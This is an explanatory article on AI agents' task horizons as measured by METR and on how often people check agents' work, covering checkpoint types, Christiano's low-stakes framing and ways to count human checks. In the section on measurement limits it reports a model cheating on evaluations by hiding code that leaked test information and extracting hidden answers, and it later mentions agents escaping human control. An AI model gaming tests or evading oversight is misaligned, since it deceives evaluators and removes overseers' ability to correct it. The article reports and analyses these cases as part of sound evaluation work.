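# Longer autonomous AI tasks and the frequency of human checks

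## What are task horizons and human checkpoints?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop, for example to run code, call outside services or send messages. It uses the result of each step to take the next, until it reaches its goal or stops short of it. Agents can finish much longer tasks than they could a few years ago, but the people who assign those tasks are still responsible for the results, so they must decide when to check the work and how closely.

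A task horizon, or time horizon, is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Length is measured by how long a skilled person would need. A checkpoint is a point at which a person can inspect an agent's work and stop, correct or redirect it. Task horizons have been growing, but it is much less clear how that growth affects checkpoints, partly because both terms are easy to misread.

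### A coding agent at work

Claude Code is a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. It runs in a programmer's terminal, the window for typing commands to a computer. In its guide for developers, Anthropic gives the example of a programmer asking the agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The agent runs the project's tests and gets three failures. It opens auth.ts and its test file, edits the code, and runs the tests again. All three now pass, and the agent says so in a short message.

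Each action that an agent takes through a tool is a tool call, and this repair took five: two test runs, two file reads and an edit. The model chose its next calls after seeing the results of earlier ones, so the programmer can't know at the outset exactly what the agent will do. A bigger job, such as restructuring the login code and updating its tests, can take dozens of calls.

The word "turn" has two meanings. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use agents, a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, has a question or is interrupted. By that definition, the repair took one turn. The developer guide uses "turn" for a single pass through the loop, so by its definition the repair took four. SyFI, a University of Washington collection of recorded coding-agent work, instead calls the longer stretch a "request" and a single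 model call an "agent step". The longer sense is the useful one for supervision because it shows how far the agent goes on one instruction.

A session is a conversation of several turns that the programmer can leave and resume later. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the program writes every message, tool call and result in the session to a log, a plain text file on the programmer's own machine. Without the log, anyone who had been away from the screen would have only the finished code and the agent's own account of its work.

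### Three clocks

Human-equivalent time is how long a skilled person would need for the task. Time horizons come in this unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. They timed professionals on a set of software and research tasks, had AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the human time:

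p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the typical time taken by the people who succeeded at the task, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. h is the agent's 50% time horizon, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The tasks range from picking out the shell script among four file names (3 seconds), through writing a program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), to rewriting a tool that simulates trades so that it runs thirty times faster (8 hours). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's figures. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) later reported, citing an article in The Information, that the best models had reached tasks that take a person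 about a working week.

A task's length in hours depends on who does it. METR's professionals started each task without prior context, as a new hire or freelancer would. On a small set of repairs to METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If a similar ratio holds elsewhere, an "eight-hour" task could take a supervisor who knows the code well about an hour.

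An agent's running time is the time between its start and its stop, including any wait for a slow tool. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that a time horizon is not the agent's running time, though people often take it to mean that. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and need to look up less. Running time also depends on factors unrelated to ability. For example, Anthropic offers a mode in which its model Opus 4.6 produces output 2.5 times as fast as usual.

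A comparison in Anthropic's study shows how easily a task horizon can be confused with the time an agent spends working. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, while in Claude Code only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures difficulty and the second elapsed time, but then suggests that together they show people giving agents less latitude than the agents could handle. That may well be true, and Anthropic has other grounds for it, but these two figures don't establish it, because an agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes.

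The supervisor's working time is the time a person spends writing the request, answering questions, reading the output and fixing what is wrong. A time horizon gives no information about this time. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) points out that learning how much agents speed up research would require recording the time people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, which calls for much richer data, such as screen recordings.

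Suppose a programmer gives an agent a task that would take a skilled person eight hours, and the agent runs for forty minutes. The programmer spends one minute reading and approving its plan, does something else, and then spends four minutes reading the finished code. Those five minutes of attention come to about one minute for every hour and a half of work that a person would have done. We can't tell from these figures whether five minutes was too little, and it may have been plenty if the code has good tests.

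### Checkpoints, and checks

The programmer in that example used two checkpoints, the plan and the finished code. Checkpoints come in four forms:

- Approval before an action: the agent waits until a person allows a particular tool call, such as deleting a file.
- Live interruption: a person who is watching stops the agent, or sends it a correction, while it is still working.
- A milestone: the agent delivers an intermediate result that someone defined in advance, and the next stage begins only once a person has judged it.
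- Review afterwards: a person reads the finished work, or the log of how the agent produced it, after the actions have already taken effect.

Claude Code has several kinds of human checkpoint. In Manual mode, according to Anthropic, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it explores the project and writes a proposal, and in most sessions it cannot edit the code until the programmer approves, so the plan is in effect an early milestone. A third setting allows file edits without asking, for programmers who would rather review all the changes together later. The programmer can also press Escape at any time to cancel what the agent is doing, or type a correction, which reaches the agent as soon as the current tool calls finish.

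Anthropic also uses the word "checkpoint" for the copy of a file that Claude Code saves before editing it. The copy lets the user undo the edit, but saving it doesn't involve anyone checking for mistakes.

A checkpoint, in the sense of inspection, gives a person a chance to check the agent's work, but the person may not use it. A programmer who presses "yes" without reading has passed a checkpoint without checking anything, and a log that nobody opens provides no check either. Intervention is a further step, in which the person stops, corrects or redirects the agent. A company can therefore truthfully say that its product offers many opportunities for human control even if people exercise very little.

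Anthropic concludes from its study that people can oversee an agent well without approving each action, as long as they are "in a position to intervene when it matters". That seems a fair criticism of compulsory approval prompts, but the principle doesn't address how often people notice in time that they need to intervene.

Checks can also happen without a person making them. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews most actions before they run and blocks those it classes as risky, so the programmer sees few prompts. This second model may catch more risky actions than a tired person would, but its reviews are not human checkpoints, and anyone counting approvals has to decide whether to include them.

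### Does a longer task mean fewer checks?

A longer task usually needs more tool calls, and a person who must approve every one is tied to the agent for as long as it runs. People were less involved in the complex work Anthropic examined, and Anthropic says this is likely partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. It also suggests that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence anyway.

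Long tasks are also hard to inspect one piece at a time, almost by definition. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what the agent has already tried. A reviewer who joins late has a lot to catch up on before they can usefully check the work.

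None of this determines the number of checks. If the invented programmer's tasks doubled to sixteen human hours and the model became twice as fast, the agent would still run for forty minutes. The programmer might then check four times, twice as before, or only once, skipping the plan and reading the final code. With two checks, the number of checks per hour of running time would stay the same, but each check would cover eight hours of human work instead of four, so the number per hour of human-equivalent work would fall by half. Any claim about how often people check an agent therefore needs to state its unit.

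The agent's own behaviour can also increase the number of human checks. In a sample of 500,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest, and that people also interrupted it more often on complex goals. So on hard tasks, people can approve individual steps less often while questions and interruptions become more common. Fewer interventions may not reduce the supervisor's work, either. METR expects that an agent needing half as many interventions would probably fail in more complicated ways, and that each intervention would take more human labour.

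### When can a check wait?

How soon a person needs to check an AI system's work depends on what an unnoticed error can do in the meantime. In *Low stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain it. This is the favourable case, because when such a system starts to behave badly, people can collect examples and retrain it before anything irreversible happens. Christiano suggests solving this special case first, to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from that of preventing rare catastrophic failures.

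His formal version uses a bound, ρ, on how much difference any single decision can make, and a latency, k, which is roughly the number of further decisions the system may make before training has accounted for a given one. The product ρk is the total damage the system can do before correction arrives, and the setting is low-stakes only if this is small compared with everything at stake. The goal is to keep the system's total loss over T decisions, relative to a well-aligned system, within the order of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks the longer the system runs.

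Christiano was writing about retraining, which differs from a programmer reading a log, but the same arithmetic applies if detection delay, the time between an error and someone noticing it, takes over most of the role of k. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that no single action by an agent can cost more than £10 to put right. If somebody always notices trouble and stops the agent within 20 actions, the most it can cost is £200. If nobody reads the log until the next morning, by which time the agent has taken 2,000 actions, the longer delay alone raises the maximum to £20,000.

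Quick detection doesn't help when a single action is ruinous, because ρ is then large and even a delay of one action is too long. Being able to undo actions keeps ρ small. Claude Code's saved copies make file edits reversible, but they don't cover actions on remote systems such as databases, which Anthropic leaves to permission settings. An action that nobody can reverse has to be checked beforehand, because later review comes too late however frequent it is.

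Checks also work only if the reviewer can recognise the error, and no schedule can ensure that. Christiano raises this as an objection to his own simplification. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change has to take place in small steps over thousands of days. He thinks AI could still do enormous harm there, because things could deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces each of which humans cannot understand". A reviewer could look at every piece on the day it happened and still not see what was going wrong.

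## How fast are agents' tasks getting longer?

In early 2023, the best AI agents in METR's tests succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes. By spring 2026, the length of the tasks they completed at that rate had grown to at least 16 hours. But METR uses self-contained problems that a computer can mark. On the work that researchers give to agents, the equivalent figure seems to be a few hours at most.

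### How METR gets its numbers

METR bases a task's length on how long people take to complete it. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks and collected more than 800 timed human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. For 21 tasks without human timings, they used researchers' estimates.

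Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length. On the two sets of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, so some hard tasks may look shorter than they are. METR's later study of other kinds of work, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, adjusts for this where the data is available. If the people who finish a task take four hours but half of those who try it fail, the adjusted length is eight hours. The study leaves METR's own software tasks unadjusted because many of the human failures had causes that don't apply to models.

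METR then runs agents on the same tasks. It connects each model to a program that gives it tools and runs it in a loop, and the model attempts every task several times (eight in the original study; METR now says six). Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark is roughly what a competent person achieves. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent got the score without doing the task, and rescore them.

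METR then fits its logistic curve to the results, counting task length in doublings. The slope β averages about 0.6 on METR's suite. At that slope, a model with a 16-hour horizon would succeed on about 92% of one-hour tasks, 77% of four-hour tasks, 65% of eight-hour tasks and 35% of 32-hour tasks.

A model may reliably succeed on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and reliably fail on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was around 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

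METR estimates the growth rate by plotting the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fitting a straight line. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the line's slope than in any single model's horizon, because unusually easy tasks in the suite would make every model's horizon too long but change the slope much less.

### The series so far

In January 2026 METR replaced its original task suite with Time Horizon 1.1, a larger suite with more long tasks. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in the regularisation, the part of the curve-fitting that pulls estimates towards moderate values. METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) says the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The table uses the new suite throughout and marks figures from before the correction.

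| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Before or after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | before |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour | before |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | before |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | before |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 14.5 hours | before |
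| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours | after |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | after |

Opus 4.6 has two rows because METR published its first figure for the model less than two weeks before the correction. Comparing the old figure for Opus 4.5 with the new one for Opus 4.6 understates the growth between them.

The change of task suite made more difference than the correction, at least for GPT-5. Its horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite and more than half as long again on the new one. A horizon quoted without its suite and date could therefore differ considerably from another figure for the same model.

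### Three months, four months or seven

Kwa and colleagues found that agents' time horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. After changing its task suite, METR recalculated the long-run doubling time as 196 days. METR (2026) also reported shorter doubling times of 131 days for a trend line starting in 2023 and 89 days for one starting in 2024.

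Doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, doubling every four months by eight, and doubling every 89 days by about 17.

Most of the difference comes from the starting year. Progress was slower before 2024, so a line that starts with GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds, averages slow years with fast ones. The original paper already showed signs of the change, since the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days and OpenAI's o3 was clearly above the long-run trend. The long-run figure also combines results from the old and new task suites, because METR reused its old results for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running them on the new tasks.

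Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Anthropic wrote "roughly every four months" in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

The March correction can't explain much of the gap between 89 days and four months. A 20% cut is about a third of one doubling, and there were about eight doublings in the two years that the 89-day figure covers. Even if the whole cut fell on the newest models, the doubling time would rise to about 93 days. The gap more likely arises because the two-year trend line depends on a few record-setting models, each with a wide margin of error, so one or two strong results near the end can make it noticeably steeper. Four months is close to METR's own figure for the period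 since 2023 and seems the better estimate of the recent pace, though a doubling time of three months for part of that time is quite possible.

### Why the measurements have run out of room

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the Time Horizon 1.1 suite. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails, and the suite has few tasks that long. Few of the longest tasks have measured human completion times, so their lengths are often estimates.

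The curve is also shallow. At a slope of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon should pass about 65% of eight-hour tasks, and one with a 32-hour horizon about 77%. If the suite had ten such tasks, the second model would pass about one more than the first. A single faulty task, or one that suits a particular model, could therefore make that model's horizon look twice as long.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run on the same standard agent program. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Depending on how METR counted the cheating, Sol's horizon was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than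 270 hours. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, which is more than eighteen months of growth at a four-month doubling time. METR adds that the prompts used in an evaluation can also affect how often a model cheats.

METR has since tried other kinds of evidence. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 examined whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic (METR, 2026). METR had ten working days of access and used five difficult tasks. One was to assess a set of conceptual arguments, and another was a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model quickly.

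In November, Kinniment and colleagues published the update to METR's horizon measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially. The new suite can measure longer horizons, but the human times for the added tasks are estimates, so it is still uncertain how long the hardest ones take people.

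The open-ended tasks gave weaker results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 are now "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish.

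### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR's main series covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its 2025 study of other domains took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long people need for their tasks, and fitted the same sort of curve to published scores. The results varied enormously:

- Science questions, competition maths and programming had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months.
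- Using a computer through its screen or a web browser had horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. They were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind.
- Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.

The models have improved a great deal since, so the absolute figures are out of date. The spread between domains is more useful, because it shows that a horizon measured on coding can't be applied to office work. Some of the computer-use gap may come from poor tools, a problem that could go away quickly. In one benchmark, 75% of the failures examined were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks.

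In some domains, a time horizon is not a meaningful measure. For questions about videos, models did only slightly worse on long videos than on short ones, so the curve of success rate against length was almost flat and the point where it crossed 50% meant very little. METR also found that the price of freelance programming jobs did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do them.

The estimates are rough. Many of the benchmarks had no human timings, and where the researchers had only an overall score, they assumed a slope of 0.6. They also expect benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, because tasks that are cheap to run and score are easy to train models on. They had almost no data on management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

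### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete tasks from its own researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These rates exclude successes that needed human help. In an earlier OpenAI report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

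A rough conversion to METR's scale, which treats each band as its middle length and assumes METR's type of curve, puts the 50% point at a little under one hour in March and a little over two hours in October. That would be a doubling about every five months, not far from METR's pace. But the calculation uses only two points per month, and the March value lies outside the range of both. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so part of the rise may not come from better models.

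Success rates depend heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. By broader category, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Someone supervising several agents at OpenAI would therefore learn more about their chances of success from the type of task than from its length, at least when the lengths differ by only a few hours.

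The figure for real work is a few hours, while METR measured at least 16 hours for a model tested in March. Part of the discrepancy may be that newcomers to a codebase take longer than people who already know it. Kwa and colleagues found a 5- to 18-fold gap between contractors and maintainers. Dividing 16 hours by that gap gives about 50 minutes to three hours, which is in the range of OpenAI's results. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, this could explain much of the discrepancy.

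The true gap is probably larger, because OpenAI's October models are newer than the one METR tested in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap at OpenAI is 33-fold at an 80% success rate, and growing. However, he extrapolated his benchmark figure from models' scores on a general index of AI capability rather than using a METR measurement. He used a rule of thumb that five points on the index double the horizon, so the size of his gap depends on that rule still holding for the newest models.

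His explanation is easier to accept than his number. A benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, which leaves out much of what makes ordinary work difficult. Kwa and colleagues had scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But performance on the messier tasks was improving at a similar rate, so the finding is better evidence for a persistent gap than for a widening one. METR has also found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

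Results on real tasks can also understate what agents can do, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible requests and the agents' tools sometimes fail. Naam adjusted OpenAI's figures upwards for this and still found a large gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual work from Epoch AI, the research institute that publishes the capability index. None of them, including the two that top the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

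## Which time horizon shows how long an agent can be left alone?

No time horizon shows how long an agent can be left alone. A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model completes at a given success rate, while the time a person can safely leave an agent alone depends mostly on what happens when it fails. Anyone quoting a horizon still has to choose a success rate, and the choice matters a lot because, for a single model, the 50% horizon can be nearly five hours, the 80% horizon under half an hour and the 99% horizon a few seconds.

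### One curve, any success rate

METR does not test models separately at 50% and 80%. It fits one curve to each model's results and works out both horizons from it. With task length counted in doublings, the curve is:

p = σ(β · log₂(h / t))

As before, p is the chance of success, t the task's length, h the 50% horizon and β the slope. Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate:

t = h ÷ 2^(L / β), where L = ln(p / (1 − p))

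L is the logarithm of the odds of success. It is 0 at 50%, 1.39 at 80% (odds of 4 to 1) and 4.60 at 99% (odds of 99 to 1). The 80% horizon is therefore 1.39/β doublings shorter than the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 4.60/β doublings shorter. The steeper the curve, the closer together the horizons are. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an equivalent formula.

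On METR's original task suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to the METR announcement reproduced in the online discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. The 50% horizon is 10.7 times the 80% horizon, or 3.42 doublings, so the slope is 1.39 ÷ 3.42, about 0.41 log-odds per doubling. At that slope, the 99% horizon is 11.3 doublings below the 50% horizon, or about 7 seconds.

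For the early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gives a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. If the 50% horizon were exactly 16 hours, the slope would be about 0.59 and the 99% horizon would be about 4 minutes.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Slope per doubling | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (original suite) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.41 | about 7 seconds |
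| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 16 h (lower bound) | 3 h 06 min | 0.59 | about 4 minutes |

The slopes and 99% horizons in the table are simple arithmetic on METR's figures. METR publishes no 99% horizons, for good reasons.

### Why the 99% figures are unreliable

If Mythos Preview's 50% horizon were really 32 hours and its 80% horizon were still 3 hours 6 minutes, the curve would be shallower, and the 99% horizon would fall from about 4 minutes to about 50 seconds. The model would seem less reliable on very short tasks only because it was better at very long ones.

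The same thing can happen to the 80% horizon. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) explains that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. This probably affected Opus 4.5. METR attributed the gap between the model's two horizons to a flatter curve, caused by its relatively good results on longer tasks. One participant in the discussion reported that the model had passed about a quarter of the two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of the 4-to-16-hour ones. The curve can't fit that pattern because it only falls as tasks get longer.

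The slope is also hard to estimate for any one model. METR compared several ways of fitting the curve by leaving a family of similar tasks out of the fit and predicting the model's results on it. The fit that gave every model the same slope predicted best. With the average slope of about 0.6, Opus 4.5's 99% horizon would be about 86 seconds instead of 7.

The curve means little at the extremes. The slope that gives Opus 4.5 a 99% horizon of 7 seconds also gives it a 1% horizon of about 12,500 hours, or six years of full-time work, although METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours. A seven-second task is a quiz question, such as which of four files is most likely to contain a password. In Kwa and colleagues' published results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older and much weaker model, had a success rate on such tasks that rounds to 100%. The true 99% horizon of Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks is therefore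 probably longer than 7 seconds.

Multiplying the success rates of short tasks also doesn't give the success rate of a long one. Sixteen hours contains 240 stretches of four minutes. If Mythos Preview had an independent 99% chance of completing each, it would finish a 16-hour task about 9% of the time, whereas the curve gives 50%. One likely reason is that agents notice and fix some of their own mistakes. Another is that failures cluster on particular tasks, which an agent gets wrong on every attempt. In either case, the four-minute figure is not a sound basis for deciding how often people should check an agent's work.

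METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length. Its current suite has 228 tasks for the whole range from one second to more than 20 hours (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026).

### When the test is at fault

Some failures come from flawed tasks, with unclear instructions or a scoring program that rejects a good answer. These flaws matter much more when measuring high success rates. Suppose 2% of the tasks at every length are impossible to pass. A model that succeeds on 51% of sound tasks would then score 50% overall, which shortens its 50% horizon by only about 5%. But no model could score above 98% at any length, so every model's 99% horizon would be zero. METR says a test of 99% reliability would need errors in far fewer than 1% of its tasks.

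Failures on easy tasks also distort the 80% horizon. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of short tasks and the model succeeds on only 90%, the fitting method penalizes those failures heavily and flattens the whole curve to reduce the penalty. METR measured the effect by refitting the curve as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

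That calculation is too generous because it treats every failure on a short task as spurious, and models do sometimes fail easy tasks. A person handing over work would want those failures to count. Flawed tasks also have some bearing on delegation, because people give agents ambiguous or impossible requests too. It then matters whether the agent reports the problem or returns something plausible and wrong, and METR's pass mark doesn't distinguish between the two.

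*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks that take people the same time vary widely in difficulty for a model. Someone delegating work needs to know the model's chance of success on a task picked at random. If the model has an 80% chance on a task of average difficulty, its chance on a random one is lower, because the hard tasks lower the average more than the easy ones raise it.

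METR staff replied that their curve already includes this effect because they fit it to easy and hard tasks together. The reanalysis's author withdrew the claim that METR had used only tasks of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the differences in difficulty in the reanalysis were really errors in the estimated human times. METR's figures seem closer to the truth than the ten-times-shorter ones, but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

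### What a pass or a fail leaves out

METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail, so a harmless failure counts the same as a disastrous one. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and sorted them by cause. In half, the agent abandoned the task midway and submitted either nonsense or an unchecked answer. A supervisor would spot the nonsense at once but might accept the unchecked answer. The researchers put both in one category because they were interested in why agents fail.

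METR's tasks also give agents few chances to do damage. Kwa and colleagues say that very few of them penalize a single mistake. They scored the tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, including whether a weak professional would have more than a one-in-five chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the work, and whether the task lacks a ready way to check an answer. The worst result of an irreversible mistake on these tasks is a lower score. The average task had 3.2 of the 16 features, and none had more than 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

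Code that passes automated tests isn't always acceptable. In METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), an agent's code for a small set of real software tasks often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed manual review. In a later METR study, recounted on the engineering blog emptysqua.re, maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that passed a widely used benchmark's automated tests. Some changes broke unrelated code or didn't fix the bug, while others only ignored the project's conventions. The blogger reasonably adds that human contributors also rarely get a change accepted on the first try, and that the agents might have succeeded after some discussion.

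A supervisor's own estimate of how long a job takes can also mislead. In one of the real tasks that Kwa and colleagues took from METR's code, adding simple comments to ten files took a maintainer five minutes and an outside contractor 93. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 made about 30 attempts between them and never completed it. Current models are far better, but METR still measures their horizons by how long tasks take contractors.

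### A horizon for each purpose

The 50% horizon is the best choice for tracking progress, because the middle of the fitted curve depends least on rare events. Kwa and colleagues found almost the same doubling time at 50% and at 80% (207 and 204 days), although the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter. METR expects a similar trend at higher success rates. The advantage of the 50% horizon is smaller for the newest models, because METR's suite has few long tasks. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7 when METR left out the publicly available tasks, mostly because the model did very well on a handful of machine-learning problems.

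The 80% horizon suits questions about delegation better, though an agent still fails about one in five tasks of that length. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses this measure. The median expert gave even odds that a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. Experts expected the best 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. METR added Mythos Preview, with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, before the survey closed.

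Whether 80% is enough depends on how easily the supervisor can check the result. Suppose a job would take the supervisor three hours and checking the agent's version takes 15 minutes. If the agent succeeds half the time and the supervisor redoes the failures by hand, the job takes the supervisor 105 minutes on average. At 80%, it takes 51 minutes. Delegation saves time if the success rate exceeds the checking time divided by the time the supervisor would need to do the job, about 8% here.

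This assumes that the check catches every failure and that failures only waste time. Without a reliable check, the supervisor has to rely on the agent's success rate. METR says that some tasks that are hard to verify and need high reliability are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, but its data can't give a dependable time horizon at that level.

A fixed percentage also doesn't account for the alternative, which is often to give the job to a person who might fail too. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore measures the longest task on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% trend over the same period. Comparing models with people makes sense, but the human data are poor. METR's pay scheme encouraged contractors to guess or give up early on hard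 tasks, so their 50% horizon was about an hour and a half, though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. A model can therefore be more reliable than these contractors but less reliable than a colleague who intends to finish the job.

Knowing the particular task is often more useful than knowing either horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably. Agents have also done better than their horizons suggest on very well-specified jobs that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a compiler. A supervisor who can recognise such jobs could safely delegate some work far beyond the 80% horizon, and might choose not to delegate some work well below it.

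For safety, the severity of failures matters more than their frequency. For example, one agent might fail 200 of 1,000 tasks, each time leaving broken code in a private copy that its owner throws away. Another might fail only 10 of 1,000, but send customers' bank details to a stranger in one of those failures. The second agent is the one that needs watching, even though its success rate is much higher.

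A high failure rate is not very reassuring if the danger is that an agent might succeed at something harmful. The reviewer at emptysqua.re points out that an agent trying to escape human control would need to succeed only once. The relevant measure for this risk is the longest harmful task the agent could complete at least once in many attempts, which may be far longer than its 50% horizon.

How long a person can leave an agent alone therefore depends largely on what the agent can access. If it can change only a private copy of some files, its owner can leave it running overnight at a 50% success rate and lose at most the night's work and the cost of running the model. If it can also delete records that nobody can restore, even a 99% success rate isn't high enough to leave it unattended.

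## How can the frequency of human checks be measured?

Checkpoint density is the number of human checks per unit of agent work. There seems to be no standard way to calculate it. Companies and researchers count different things as checks and use different units of work, so the same session can look closely supervised by one measure and almost unsupervised by another.

### What to count

An agent's permission prompts are the easiest checks to count because the software can log each one. But the count depends heavily on the product's settings and includes prompts that people approve without reading. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on agents, argues that evaluations of oversight should go beyond checking for an approval button and measure how well people detect problems and intervene, how long that takes, how much mental effort it requires and whether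 the work recovers.

Counting only the prompts that people read would be better, but software can't observe reading. It can record that a prompt stayed open for ten minutes, but not whether the person studied it or was away from the screen. Reading doesn't guarantee understanding either. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident while missing defects.

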